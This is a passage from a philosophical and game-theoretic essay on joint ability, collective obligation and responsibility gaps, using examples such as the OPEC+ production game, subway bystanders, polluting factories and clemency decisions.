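This is the same problem as with the matching-dial lock. With more options and more knowledge, the pair has lost its joint ability. The proof assumes that P and Q have no convention that would solve the problem, such as "whoever knows both combinations does everything".

### What talking, rules and salience contribute

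A *convention* in this sense is a rule that all the agents believe they will follow. It can restore joint ability by removing strategies that the agents had no reason to discard themselves. Liu and colleagues add the discarding procedure to ATL∗, along with a way to express commitments to strategies. In one of their examples, two cars drive towards each other on a four-lane road and can change lanes at every step. Neither car can discard any of its strategies, because each strategy avoids some collisions that the others don't, so the cars are not jointly able to avoid a crash. If a traffic rule keeps one car out of Lane 4, they become jointly able to avoid one, because the other car can always drive there.

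More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that a coalition has joint ability exactly when, after all the discarding, at least one member has a strategy that works against everything that remains. With infinitely many strategies, the discarding can continue until none are left, so their definition excludes that case. They also show that a computer can check such claims in exponential time if strategies depend only on the current state.

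*A Modal Logic for Joint Abilities of Structured Strategies with Bounded Complexity* (Jin, Liu and Xiong, 2025) gives algorithms that search for a suitable rule. In one example, two squirrels are at opposite corners of a small grid, with acorns at the other two corners. The squirrels can each get an acorn if one goes east and the other west, or if one goes north and the other south, but other combinations can send both to the same acorn. The algorithm looks for two strategies for one squirrel that each work in cases where the other strategy doesn't, and disables one of them. Here it finds a rule that forbids the first squirrel's strategy of heading east until it sees an acorn. The rule needn't be fair or lead to a better route than the one it forbids, since its only purpose is to leave a single plan.

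Jin and colleagues also limit how complicated the agents' strategies can be, and find that raising the limit can create or destroy joint ability. In one version of the grid, a longer rule lets the first squirrel detour to a third acorn, a plan that works whichever way the second squirrel goes. In another version, walls leave only one simple plan, and allowing more complicated routes adds a competing one.

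Communication can also settle which plan to use. If Dora can tell Emil, "I'm choosing left", his choice is easy. But the message has to supply what the agents are missing. Ghaderi and colleagues can treat being told a lock's combination like reading it. In the last version of the safe, though, Q already knows both combinations, and the two agents lack an understanding of who will do what.

People often coordinate without either rules or messages. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that they do so by choosing whatever stands out to everyone, a property now usually called *salience*. If somebody had painted "left" red on both dials, Dora and Emil would probably both choose it. But left would still work only in the cases where it worked before, so the paint makes no difference to the discarding procedure. Hawke also leaves salience out, while acknowledging that real people use it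 to overcome such problems. In these theories, a pair counts as unable if they can't be sure of success by reasoning from the goal and the structure of the game alone, even though they might succeed almost every time with a red mark to guide them.

### When members would rather not

Everyone in these examples wants the group to succeed. Hawke explicitly assumes this and calls it *solidarity*, meaning that each member treats the coalition's goal as their own. Ghaderi and colleagues ask whether agents know enough to reach a goal "should they choose to do so". The OPEC+ negotiations of 2020 show what can happen without solidarity. The table gives the payoffs to Saudi Arabia and Russia, in that order, from the game in *Collective Agency and Coalitional Power in Games*.

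| | US output low | US output high |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cut production** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |
| **Only Saudi Arabia cuts** | 1, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Only Russia cuts** | 4, 1 | 3, 1 |
| **Neither cuts** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

The two countries can guarantee themselves at least 2 each if both cut, whatever the United States does. Neither can guarantee itself more than 1 alone. But if Russia cuts and American output is high, Saudi Arabia gets 2 by cutting and 3 by overproducing. If American output is not high, it gets 4 either way. Saudi Arabia therefore never loses by overproducing and sometimes gains, and Russia has the same incentive if Saudi Arabia cuts.

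The coordination problem depends on whether American output is low or high. By the article's figures, when American output is low and one country cuts, the other gets 4 whether it cuts or overproduces. Its reason to overproduce is the fear of being the only one to cut, which would leave it with 1 instead of 2. If each country were confident that the other would cut, neither would lose by cutting too. The article calls this a classic prisoner's dilemma, but in such a game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. When American output is high, confidence doesn't help, because a country that is sure the other will cut gains by overproducing.

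Talking is then not enough because, as Hawke points out about the prisoner's dilemma, the players also need binding commitments to common goals. A fine for overproducing would provide such a commitment. If the fine were greater than 1, cutting would be a country's better choice in every case in the table. But the two countries have no authority above them that could collect it.

### Is unwillingness a kind of inability?

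*Collective Agency and Coalitional Power in Games* concludes that we can't simply say that the pair has the power to cut production together. They would have it only if they could make credible commitments, so a group that could do something only under a binding agreement is not yet able to do it. The article therefore proposes a stricter notion, which requires a coalition to have a *stable* joint action, one that ensures the result and that no member has sufficient reason to abandon.

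Members differ in what they consider sufficient reason to abandon a joint action. *Cautious* members abandon it only if they are guaranteed to be better off, while *bold* ones do so if they might be. The article treats the joint cut as unstable even for "weakly cautious" countries, because defecting would change Saudi Arabia's possible payoffs from 4 or 2 to 4 or 3. But under the article's main definition of caution, every possible result of defecting would have to be better than every possible result of cutting. Since 3 is less than 4, the joint cut would be stable. Whether the pair has this kind of ability therefore depends on its members' responses to risk as well as their payoffs.

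Stable ability can also disappear when a coalition gains members. The larger coalition can still perform the old joint action, but a new member may have a reason not to do its part.

The opposing view is that unwillingness explains why a group doesn't use an ability it has. Lawford-Smith defends the corresponding claim about individuals, using a case from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. A procrastinating professor is asked to review a book. The best thing he could do is accept and write the review, but if he accepts, he won't write it. Jackson and Pargetter suggest that what he should do depends on which options we consider. If we leave out "accept and write the review", he should refuse. Lawford-Smith replies that the professor has only one set of options, which includes accepting and writing the review even though he won't write it.

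This reply is persuasive because, if unwillingness were inability, the subway passengers could make themselves unable to stop the beating, and so excuse themselves, just by not wanting to get involved. The reply also applies to the OPEC+ countries. "Both cut" remains one of their joint actions even if neither wants to do its part.

But one member's unwillingness can limit what another is able to do. Lawford-Smith imagines that Kewa, one of the four movers who dropped the piano, expects the others to flee because they can't bear to see a child suffer. If they do flee, Kewa can't lift the piano, however willing he is. Whether the four of them could have lifted it depends on whether the other three could have stayed. If those three just preferred to leave, the group was able to lift it, but if they panicked so badly that they couldn't bring themselves to stay, they resemble Lehrer's man with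 the red sweets, and the group may have been unable.

Ability and willingness can also vary separately in practice. Sabin and Reed-Tsochas, in *Able but Unwilling to Enforce*, studied group lending in Sierra Leone, combining fieldwork with data on 5,487 group repayments. Closer ties among borrowers made them better able to punish members who didn't cooperate, and up to a point this increased cooperation. Beyond that point, their growing unwillingness to punish one another outweighed their greater ability to do so, and repayments fell. In groups that had split into disconnected subgroups, borrowers were more willing to punish defectors in the other subgroup but couldn't do so effectively. Lenders therefore need different remedies for unwillingness and inability to punish.

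The case for requiring a binding agreement is strongest when we ask what each member can rely on. Saudi Arabia can't ensure that Russia cuts, and coalition logic already captures this, because ⟨Saudi Arabia⟩(Russia cuts) is false. A binding agreement would change this by giving Russia a reason to keep its word. Without one, each country can fairly say that it couldn't count on the other, but not that there was nothing they could have done together.

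## Who has a group's ability, and what can the group be obliged to do?

Suppose Saudi Arabia and Russia could have cut production together. Neither country had that ability alone, and it seems odd to treat the pair as a third party with a will of its own. The formal definition doesn't settle who had the ability, because a coalition is any set of agents, and whether ⟨C⟩φ holds depends only on what their actions would lead to. But anyone who thinks that a group *ought* to have done something needs to know who had the ability, since a duty must belong to someone who was able to fulfil it.

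Philosophers have given four main answers. The easiest case is an organised group such as a company, which Christian List and Philip Pettit (2011) treat as a *group agent* with its own aims and beliefs. On this view, Amazon's ability to improve its working conditions belongs to Amazon itself. Albertzart does not consider such an ability joint, because it belongs to a single agent, the company.

A group can be an agent without much organisation. In *What 'We'?*, Lawford-Smith (2015) adapts conditions for group agency from Pettit and David Schweikard: somebody sets common goals and a procedure for assigning roles, at least two people intend to take the results into account in their own decisions, and somebody assigns the roles. The four piano movers can meet these conditions through their company, but passengers sitting silently in a subway car don't.

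The most common view in recent work is that when people aren't organised, the ability belongs to a *plurality*, meaning several agents together who don't form a further agent. Wringe explains this in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* by comparing two sentences. "The students entered the building" normally means that each student entered it, but "The students surrounded the building" can be true although no student surrounded it. Similarly, several people may be able to lift a rock that none of them can lift alone.

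Seumas Miller (2019), in *Joint Abilities, Joint Know-how and Collective Knowledge*, holds instead that joint abilities belong to individuals, who have them jointly. (He is not the Miller who wrote about power in game forms.) Albertzart also starts from individuals, but she thinks a joint ability is a relation between them, like marriage.

### Why Albertzart rejects the plural account

Her argument against giving the ability to a plurality has four steps:

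1. An ability relates an agent to an action, and whoever has it can choose whether to exercise it. You can choose whether to speak English, for example, but not whether to understand it when you hear it.
2. Several agents who don't form a group agent have no single will. They could choose to exercise an ability of theirs only by choosing together.
3. Choosing together is itself a joint action, so it requires a joint ability.
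4. The plural account therefore can't explain how a plurality controls its ability without assuming another joint ability.

A defender of the plural account might answer that it does give abilities to agents, just to several at once. Albertzart accepts this as a point about grammar, but says it doesn't explain how several agents can share the control that one agent normally has.

The second step is the weak point. Ada and Ben exercise their ability to open the two-of-three lock when each decides to turn a key. Each controls one part, and the pair doesn't have to choose anything further. If that is enough control, the plural account isn't circular, but it ends up close to Albertzart's own view, on which individuals do all the choosing.

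On that view, if Paul and Quentin are jointly able to lift a piano, each has the ability to lift it with the other. A joint ability must be an ability to perform a joint action. Albertzart doesn't choose between theories of joint action, but most of them require some shared goal or plan and some responsiveness to one another's intentions. People who wear a path across a lawn by taking the same short cut have no joint ability to do so.

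She also distinguishes each person's general ability from their specific ability. Hanno, a ballet dancer, can dance a pas de deux with partners of a suitable height and weight, and he keeps this general ability when no partner is around. His specific ability to dance it with Jane also depends on Jane, and he loses it if she breaks her leg. Albertzart compares this to a key, an example she takes from the philosopher Barbara Vetter. A key can open doors with a certain shape of lock even if no such door exists, but whether it can open a particular door also depends on that door.

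The specific ability also depends on whether the others are willing. Once they are, each person has full control over whether to join in. This explains control, but it also seems to excuse people who are unwilling. If every subway passenger refuses to help, none of them has the specific ability to stop the bully with the others. They keep their general abilities, but a general ability is usually not enough for a duty. For example, nobody expects a tennis player to serve without a racket, even though she has the general ability to serve.

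One of three other objections Albertzart discusses is that her account leaves out the cases people care about most. Well-off people in industrial countries can't perform a joint action against climate change, so on her account they have no joint ability to mitigate it. She replies that states, companies and individuals can still have duties here, and that when people talk about what "we" can do, they may mean an *iterated* ability, an ability to create another ability. For example, you may be unable to recite a long poem but able to learn it. Similarly, some of these people could work together to turn the larger group into a group agent, which could then act.

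Another objection is that the account implies that we have endless abilities and divides them too finely. A relation has a fixed number of places, so 99 people can't stand in the same relation as 100, even if the hundredth person contributes nothing. Albertzart answers that the two groups can still have the same *type* of joint ability, and that we have many abilities on most theories. For example, riding a bicycle involves abilities such as balancing, steering and braking.

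The last objection is that her account can't support duties that belong irreducibly to several people together. She agrees, but she doesn't think a theory of ability should be built to fit a theory of duty.

### A table and some darts

Three cases help compare these accounts with the formal guarantee. In Albertzart's first case, Adam and Bertrand carry a heavy table across a room. On days when Adam has slept well and Bertrand has had a big breakfast, either could do it alone. On other days they need each other. According to Albertzart, Seumas Miller reserves the term "joint ability" for what nobody involved could do alone, so the two men would have a joint ability only on the days when they need each other. She finds this implausible because they do the same thing together every time.

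The guarantee supports her. ⟨Adam, Bertrand⟩(the table is across the room) is true on both good and bad days, if we ignore slips. On a good day, ⟨Adam⟩(the table is across the room) is also true if Bertrand can't stop him by sitting on the table. But the guarantee is broader than Albertzart's notion, because on such a day it also holds for the group consisting of Adam and a stranger asleep in an armchair.

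The second case comes from Collins (2023), in *Abilities and Obligations*. Fifty philosophers at a conference play darts, and by sheer luck every one of them hits the bull's-eye. Collins thinks that a group is able to produce an outcome if each member is able to do a part in a pattern of behaviour that would *robustly* secure it. In most situations close to the actual one, at least one philosopher misses, so they weren't able to do it. The guarantee gives the same verdict, since no joint action of theirs rules out a miss. Even if each of them hit one time in ten, all fifty would succeed together only once in 10⁵⁰ attempts. (As with Clem's dart, the model has to include chance as a further player.)

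The final case is a crowd of 10,000 bad players who each throw one dart. If each hits the bull's-eye once in a thousand throws, the probability of at least one hit is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995 per cent. Albertzart denies that the crowd is able to hit the bull's-eye. She compares the crowd to an immortal lottery player, who is almost certain to win eventually but has no ability to pick the right numbers. She also argues that Collins has to count the crowd as able, because its success is as robust as one could wish.

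| Case | Guarantee | Guarantee with 99 per cent probability | Albertzart | Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people carry a table | yes | yes | able | able |
| Fifty philosophers all hit the bull's-eye | no | no | not able | not able |
| At least one of 10,000 bad players hits it | no | yes | not able | able |

Requiring a guarantee gives the same answers as Albertzart in all three cases, but for different reasons. The crowd can't guarantee a hit because every dart might miss, whereas Albertzart's main reason is that the players aren't acting together. To separate these reasons, suppose the players want a hit and agree that everyone will throw. They now have a shared goal and a plan, and it seems natural to say they can get a dart into the bull's-eye, just as Dora can open her lock by tossing a coin every minute, though they still can't choose which dart hits.

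### How a group's duty reaches its members

If "ought" implies "can" for groups, then a group has a duty only if it has the corresponding ability. Lawford-Smith derives a group agent's ability from the abilities of its members. The furniture company can lift the piano off the child if its members can each do their part. Each member then has a duty to do a share that suits their strength, which includes trying to persuade the others. The company's duty can't pass to each member unchanged, because Kewa can't lift the piano alone. A member's duty depends on what they reasonably believe about the others, except in the simplest kind of case.

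| Kind of case | Example | Each member must do a share unless they reasonably believe that |
|---|---|---|
| incremental good | every push eases the child's pain | (no exception) |
| joint necessity | all four movers are needed | at least one other won't do theirs |
| threshold good | any four of eight movers are enough | enough others will do theirs |
| threshold good with harm | more than four movers would get in the way | so many others will help that one more would do harm |

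If it takes all four movers to lift the piano, and each reasonably believes that another is about to run away, then none of them has a duty to lift, and the child stays under the piano. Lawford-Smith accepts this even if the movers have agreed in advance that none of them will help. They were wrong to make the agreement, but once they have made it, lifting would be futile for each of them.

The company, at least, has still failed in its duty. But if four strangers are passing on the stairs, there is no company. Each may be right that the others won't help and can't be persuaded, so each does the best they can given the others' failure. Felix Pinkert has raised the general problem that, if we judge each person only by the difference they could have made, no one is at fault when several people together produce a bad result that none of them could have improved alone. One might conclude that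 the strangers together have the duty to lift the piano.

In *Joint Oughts and the Agency Principle*, Schwenkenbecher (2021) holds that several people can jointly have an obligation, which is distinct from their individual duties to contribute but gives rise to them. She applies "ought implies can" to the people together, so if they jointly ought to do something, they must jointly be able to do it.

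Her definition of joint ability, as Albertzart quotes it, is that two agents are jointly able to do something if each can perform an action such that the two actions produce it, the actions are possible together, and the agents are "in principle capable of intentionally combining them". The first two conditions are close to a guarantee of the outcome. The third excludes people who could never act in concert, but "in principle" makes it a weak requirement.

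For Schwenkenbecher, joint ability comes in degrees, and people who are very unlikely to succeed together may have too little to have a duty. We could say that Dora and Emil have more joint ability with a telephone than without one. Collins also allows degrees of ability, which depend on how robustly the members' behaviour would secure the outcome. In her example, the East German people were more able to bring down the Berlin Wall in 1989 than in 1969 if their efforts would have succeeded in a wider range of circumstances. But early in 1989 they weren't able to make it fall on exactly 9 November.

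### Can strangers try?

Lawford-Smith thinks that only a single agent, whether a person or a group agent, can have an obligation. In one of her examples, a student misses a protest because a flatmate has locked her in the bathroom. Attending would have been consistent with the laws of nature, but the student couldn't do it. So the "can" in "ought implies can" must concern ability, which we normally test by asking whether someone would be likely to succeed if they tried. Lawford-Smith argues that we can't apply this test to "university students", because it's unclear what it would mean for that group to try.

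She also describes a cattle farm that will close if it gets orders from fewer than 60 per cent of its regular customers. One month many of them happen to fall ill, travel or get food from elsewhere, and the farm closes. This was a fluke, so it doesn't show whether the customers could close the farm together. If no new customers appear, they can, because the farm is guaranteed to close if they all stop ordering.

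Lawford-Smith thinks that when we say "we" ought to do something about poverty or the climate, we sometimes just mean that each of us ought to do something. This makes sense if the result needs everyone, or if every contribution helps, as when a charity asks the public to pay for mosquito nets. In other cases it would be bad advice. If it takes three people to push-start a car and your two friends refuse to help, you have no duty to push alone. She prefers to say that individuals ought to be responsive to one another, joining in when they see others act, or that they ought to form groups that can act.

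Blomberg and Petersson reply in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation* that several agents can try to do something together, because each can try to do their part. This reply works well for Ada and Ben, but less well for Dora and Emil, who may be trying different plans.

Wringe gives a case where trying is easy. A boat is sinking close to land, and some of the passengers can't swim. If the swimmers jump out, the crew can get everyone else ashore, but no single swimmer can save the boat by jumping. The swimmers have no time to organise. If they stay on board and the others drown, they can hardly say that they had no duty to save the others because they couldn't. The swimmers were not a group agent, but together they could have saved the other passengers. Wringe calls this the "can of plural agency".

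Wringe and Lawford-Smith disagree about a harder case, the German army in 1940. Lawford-Smith argues that the army couldn't have overthrown Hitler because its soldiers couldn't have done their parts. Spies and informants were everywhere, and a soldier who began to plan a coup would soon have confided in the wrong person and been killed. Wringe answers that if each soldier had tried in the right way, they might well have stopped him. If we think they had no duty to stop him, the reason may be the danger and their ignorance of one another's views, rather than an inability. The guarantee supports Wringe's view, but only because it leaves out how the soldiers could have found one another.

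Pinkert's definition of joint ability accounts for that difficulty. A group is immediately able to do something if exactly one pattern of action stands out as the way to do it, and each relevant member believes that their own part is needed. Dora and Emil are not immediately able, because they have two patterns to choose from. A group can also be able to do something by steps, if its members can first do something else that puts them in a position to do it, and they know this. With a telephone, Dora and Emil are able by steps, because they can first call each other and settle on one pattern.

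Wringe objects to the requirement about beliefs. Suppose some rescuers save a drowning crew one person at a time. At the start, none of them believes they can save everyone, but at each stage they see what to do next, and they would also have succeeded in a range of similar situations. It seems they were able to save the whole crew all along. Besides, if a group's duties depended on what its members believed possible, anyone could reduce those duties by spreading pessimism. For example, persuading everyone that nothing will end world hunger should not release us from a duty to end it.

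### Ability without obligation

Most people in this debate think unorganised groups have either both abilities and obligations or neither. Collins thinks large unorganised groups, such as humanity or all carbon emitters, have abilities but no obligations.

She argues that these abilities help explain what happens. A path through a forest may be an accident of how the plants grew, or the result of thousands of people walking the same way over many years. We want to distinguish these cases, even though no walker could have made the path alone and the walkers were never an agent. The group's ability also doesn't depend on exactly who does what. If one traveller can no longer afford to fly but somebody else starts felling trees, humanity can still make the planet uninhabitable.

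Collins thus rejects the first step of Albertzart's argument. On Collins's view, a group's ability has to involve its members' choices, but the group itself need not be able to choose, and its members need not be likely to do their parts. For example, humanity is able to bring it about that everyone who can touch their nose does so at four o'clock next Tuesday. This claim sounds absurd only because nobody has a reason to touch their nose then.

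Obligations are different, she argues, because they guide decisions. We make demands of adults, companies and states, which can decide whether to comply, but not of volcanoes or infants. So only something that can make decisions can have obligations, and an unorganised group can't make decisions.

To defend the last claim, Collins considers three cases and finds no group decision in any of them. If every human being independently decides to help stop climate change, there are billions of decisions but no decision by humanity. If some people persuade the others in an internet forum, each person still makes up their own mind. In the third case, two people each commit to going for a walk on condition that the other goes too. Collins doesn't count this as a group decision, because then two drivers who each decide to turn left if the other does would also form a decision-making group.

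For large groups, Collins rejects the reply that a joint obligation needs no group decision because it could guide the members' decisions. If aliens ordered us over a giant loudspeaker to halt climate change, she argues, no individual would know what to do with the order. The passengers on the sinking boat or in the subway car, however, could act on an instruction such as "Stop the beating!" Collins allows that joint obligations may be more plausible for two people, so her argument does not settle what these passengers ought to do.

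### Asking what we should do

Blomberg and Petersson try to explain when such an instruction makes sense. In their main example, Agnetha and Benny approach a burning building from opposite sides and can't communicate. One child is trapped in the first room and two are in the second. A rescue succeeds only if both adults go to the same room.

| | Benny: first room | Benny: second room |
|---|---|---|
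| **Agnetha: first room** | 1 child saved | none |
| **Agnetha: second room** | none | 2 children saved |

They should both go to the second room. But what Agnetha should do depends on what Benny does. If he goes to the first room, so should she. If both go there, each does the best they can given the other's choice, but they save one child when they could have saved two.

If Agnetha assumes that Benny is equally likely to choose either room, she expects to save half a child on average by going to the first room and one child by going to the second, so she should choose the second. But she knows that Benny can make the same calculation, so she can't consistently keep assuming that he is equally likely to choose either.

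In *team reasoning*, which the economist Michael Bacharach developed, Agnetha instead asks "What should *we* do?", sees that the best plan is for both to go to the second room, and does her part. If Benny reasons the same way, they save two children. According to Bacharach, something about a situation, such as how much people depend on each other, prompts them to see it from the group's point of view, and they don't choose to do so.

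Blomberg and Petersson propose that several people have a collective obligation to do something if and only if

- it would bring about the morally best result available;
- they are jointly able to do it in the circumstances;
- each of them is able, in the circumstances, to see things from the group's point of view and work out what the group should do.

People can have this last ability without using it. Suppose Agnetha and Benny are both weak-willed, and each knows that the other will do nothing. Then neither has an individual duty to run into the building, since going in alone would be pointless. But on this account they still have a joint duty, which they violate. The case of the four strangers seemed to call for this result. Blomberg and Petersson thus disagree with Schwenkenbecher, who thinks that joint obligations give rise to individual ones.

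The subway passengers probably meet the conditions as well, since they are in a small space, can see the attack and can talk. A random selection of people from around the world probably doesn't, and Blomberg and Petersson are sceptical about extending accounts built on small-scale cases to global problems.

On this account, the two questions can have different answers. Imagine Agnetha and Benny can each save one child alone, or save three others if they work together. On a moral view that lets people give special weight to what they do themselves, Agnetha may be permitted to make sure she saves the one child when she asks what *she* should do. When she asks what *they* should do, she must help to save the three. Blomberg and Petersson think there is no neutral standpoint for deciding which question to ask, so there may be no final answer.

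Team reasoning also works only when there is a single best plan. It picks out the second room, but it doesn't settle whether Dora and Emil should choose left or right, since both settings are equally good for the team. If opening their lock were all that was needed to save a child, whether they had a duty to open it would depend on the second condition, and therefore on whether "jointly able" requires more than a guarantee.

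Wringe (2025), in *What Can We Do?*, argues that when someone suffers a harm that collective action could have averted, those who could have contributed may appropriately feel a kind of collective regret. This regret can be appropriate, he argues, even if no individual or group agent was in a position to prevent the harm, as long as the people could have formed a suitable group agent. He takes this to suggest that groups that are not agents can have obligations.

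This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because people can also regret failing to do things they had no duty to do. Wringe's condition that people could have formed a group agent also fits an explanation based on individual duties. Each passenger in the subway car could have called on the others to act, and each may have had a duty to do so. Their shared regret may be that nobody called on the others.

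## Who is responsible when several agents could have acted differently?

None of the subway passengers could have prevented the outcome alone. Whether that excuses them depends on what responsibility requires. Under the most common definition in the formal literature, an agent is *counterfactually responsible* for a bad outcome if it happened and the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever the others did. No passenger had such a strategy, so none of them is responsible in this sense. In a single round of choices, Ada is responsible for φ if φ came about and ⟨Ada⟩¬φ was true when she chose. If people choose one after another, it is enough that she had such a strategy at some point.

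The definition comes from the principle of alternative possibilities, which says that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Modern debate about the principle goes back to a 1969 article in which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated it and argued against it. In his best-known kind of example, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to make him do it if he hesitates. Jones does it on his own initiative, so Black never steps in. Jones couldn't have done otherwise, but he seems fully responsible. In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) mention Frankfurt's cases but build on the principle anyway, as most of this literature does.

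The formal definition also goes further than the principle, because it treats having an alternative as sufficient for responsibility, not just necessary. Suppose a clerk is the only person who knows the code of a safe, and she opens it at gunpoint. She could have kept it shut by refusing, so the definition makes her responsible for the theft. The definition is therefore safer to read as a test of who could have prevented a result than as a full theory of blame.

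### Two factories and a river

Jiang and Naumov illustrate the definition in *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) with an example adapted from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Factories A and B stand on a river, and each can dump its stock of a pollutant or keep it. It takes 15 kg to kill the fish. Both factories dump at the same time, and the fish die.

| Stock of A | Stock of B | Who could have saved the fish alone? | Who is responsible? |
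|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A | A |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | A, and also B | A and B |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | neither | nobody |

With stocks of 20 and 10, B also polluted the river, but the fish would have died even if it hadn't. With 10 and 10, each factory could have saved the fish by holding back, so both are responsible. This is *diffusion of responsibility*. With 20 and 20, neither could have saved them, because the other's stock was enough to kill them. This is a *responsibility gap*. (People also use this term for harms caused by machines that are not moral agents, which is a separate problem.)

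The subway case is a gap too, since no passenger could have stopped the bully alone.

Who is responsible can depend on how we describe the harm. In an example from Mohsen and Naumov, three factories stand between three lakes, and each has to dump its pollutant into one of the two lakes next to it. It takes two portions to kill the fish in a lake. Suppose the first two factories both choose Lake B. If the harm is that the fish in Lake B died, each of them is responsible, because it could have prevented this by using its other lake. If the harm is that fish died in *some* lake, nobody is responsible, because no factory could have ruled that out alone. Switching lakes might have killed the fish in the other one.

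### Taking turns

Having the agents choose in order, with each seeing the earlier choices, can reduce a gap. Suppose both factories have 20 kg and B decides after A. If A holds back and B dumps, B is now responsible, because it knew the fish were still alive and could have kept them alive. But if A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, and A could not have guaranteed their survival beforehand, so neither is responsible. The gap shrinks from three of the four combinations to two.

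Jiang and Naumov think that traffic rules such as give-way signs and priority to the right determine which driver has to respond to the other, and so who is responsible if they crash.

The choice of order matters. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes a salsa team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume, and the team is disqualified unless Ann's costume matches at least one of the men's. They turn up in three different colours.

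| Order of choosing | Who is responsible for the disqualification? |
|---|---|
| all at once | nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles |
| Bob, Ann, Charles | Ann and Charles |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann |

Only the last order avoids both a responsibility gap and diffusion of responsibility. Having agents choose in sequence can't remove diffusion that already exists when they all choose at once, because any agent who could prevent the outcome without seeing the others' choices can still prevent it after seeing them.

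Sometimes no agent is responsible, whatever order they decide in. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. Suppose the board refuses, the state executes the prisoner, and a DNA test later proves his innocence. The board had no strategy that guaranteed his survival, since the governor might also have refused. The governor had none either, since he could not overrule the board. So neither is responsible. The same is true if the governor decides first and refuses.

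### The board that refused

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) uses Montana's clemency procedure to compare counterfactual responsibility with the "seeing to it" form that STIT logic describes. A man serving 100 years for murder in Montana petitioned for clemency in 2014. When a board's refusal of clemency is enough to ensure an execution, most people would blame the board, which is responsible in the "seeing to it" sense.

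| What happens | Who could have prevented the result? | Who sees to the result? |
|---|---|---|
| the board refuses, and he stays in prison | nobody | the board |
| the board agrees, the governor refuses, and he stays in prison | the governor | the governor |
| both agree, and he goes free | the board and the governor | nobody |

For decisions with several steps, Shi says that agents see to a result only if they can guarantee it from the start, keep that ability throughout, and remove the last alternative themselves. Removing the last alternative is not enough on its own. A doctor who leaves a dying patient unattended for six days and cures him on the seventh removes the last chance that the patient will die, but he hardly deserves praise for seeing to the recovery, because the patient might have died on any of the earlier days. Shi also rejects a definition based on who followed a plan that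 guaranteed the result, because it would punish people for their thoughts. Under that definition, a governor who had privately decided to refuse a petition would be responsible even if the board refused it first and it never reached him.

The law also holds people responsible both for ensuring an outcome and for failing to prevent one when they could have. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) discusses a California case in which a four-year-old boy got hold of a gun and accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin. The police arrested the girl's grandfather on two grounds. The first was that he had a gun, which was illegal because he was a convicted felon, so by having it he ensured that he broke the law. The second was child endangerment. He did nothing that ensured the girl's death, but he could have prevented it by locking the gun away.

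Adding "seeing to it" fills the gap for the two factories with 20 kg each, because any factory that dumps ensures that the fish die. The gap remains in the subway case, where no single passenger ensures that the beating continues and none could have prevented it.

### Blaming the smallest group

The obvious response is to blame the passengers together. Naumov and Tao define blame for coalitions as well as individuals. A coalition is blameable for φ if φ came about and the coalition had a joint action that would have prevented it. Under this definition, any two passengers are blameable, and so are all three.

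Blame combines much like ability does under superadditivity. If the harbour staff and the road crew could each have shut their own gate by dusk, and at least one gate is still open, the two groups together can be blamed for that, because together they could have shut both. This holds even if one group did its job, so blaming a coalition doesn't imply that every member did something wrong.

Adding members to a blameable coalition never removes the blame, for the same reason that it never removes the coalition's ability to guarantee an outcome. Naumov and Tao later defended this as ordinary usage in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018). For example, a headline can blame millennials for declining sales of American cheese without implying that none of them like it.

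But anyone investigating who failed will want to leave out people who could have made no difference. According to Jiang and Naumov, the standard approach is to blame only the smallest coalition that could have prevented the outcome, meaning one that contains no smaller coalition that could also have prevented it. Suppose three factories have 20 kg each, A holds back, and B and C dump. B and C could have agreed to hold back too, so they are to blame and A is not.

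In the subway example, each of the three pairs of passengers is a smallest coalition, so every passenger belongs to two. This seems fair, but it lets each passenger blame someone else. Jiang and Naumov object that blaming groups can create a "circle of blame". Blaming groups also relies on the guarantee, which assumes that the members could have coordinated.

### Responsibility for there being nobody to blame

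Shi and Jiang and Naumov propose a different remedy that keeps responsibility individual. When a bad outcome falls in the gap, meaning that nobody is responsible for it, an agent has *second-order* responsibility if the agent had a strategy that would have kept the outcome out of the gap.

In the example of the two factories with 20 kg each, A decides first and dumps. A could not have guaranteed that the fish would live. But by holding back, it could have guaranteed that either the fish would live or B would be responsible for their deaths. So A has second-order responsibility. The same reasoning applies to the board that refused clemency, because if it had supported the petition, the governor would have been responsible for any execution.

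With a third factory, we need a third order. Each factory has 20 kg, and they decide in the order A, B, C:

| Who dumps | First order | Second order | Third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| only C | C | – | – |
| B, with or without C, but not A | nobody | B | – |
| A, with or without the others | nobody | nobody | A |

If A dumps, B can no longer ensure that anyone will be responsible, and A couldn't have ensured it either, because B might have dumped. But by holding back, A could have ensured that either B or C would have first- or second-order responsibility for any deaths.

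Jiang and Naumov also give an everyday example. If a reviewer doesn't review a conference paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody assigned the paper to a reviewer, the chair has second-order responsibility. If the chair was ill and nobody had appointed a replacement, there is a second-order gap.

They prove that if *n* agents each choose once, in order, and a good outcome was possible at the start, then somebody is always responsible at some order up to *n*. Lower orders can be enough. For example, two orders cover every case when A has 20 kg and B and C have 10 kg each. Shi had already shown that the responsibility gap eventually disappears in games where agents can move repeatedly, though this may take far more orders.

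Jiang and Naumov recommend higher-order responsibility because it avoids the diffusion that comes with blaming groups. It does so in their example with three factories, but not in every case. Suppose the three passengers decide one after another, and none stands up. The first could have stood up, which would have left the second and third responsible if the beating went on. The second could also have stood up, which would have left the third responsible. So the first two both have second-order responsibility, but the third has none, because by the third's turn it was too late to stop the bully.

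This remedy works only when the agents decide in sequence. If the passengers all decide at once, the only way to avoid the gap is to stop the beating, which none of them can guarantee. The charge is also indirect. A factory that dumps 20 kg into the river has killed the fish, and it's odd to hold it responsible only for the fact that nobody is to blame for there being nobody to blame.

### Changing who decides what

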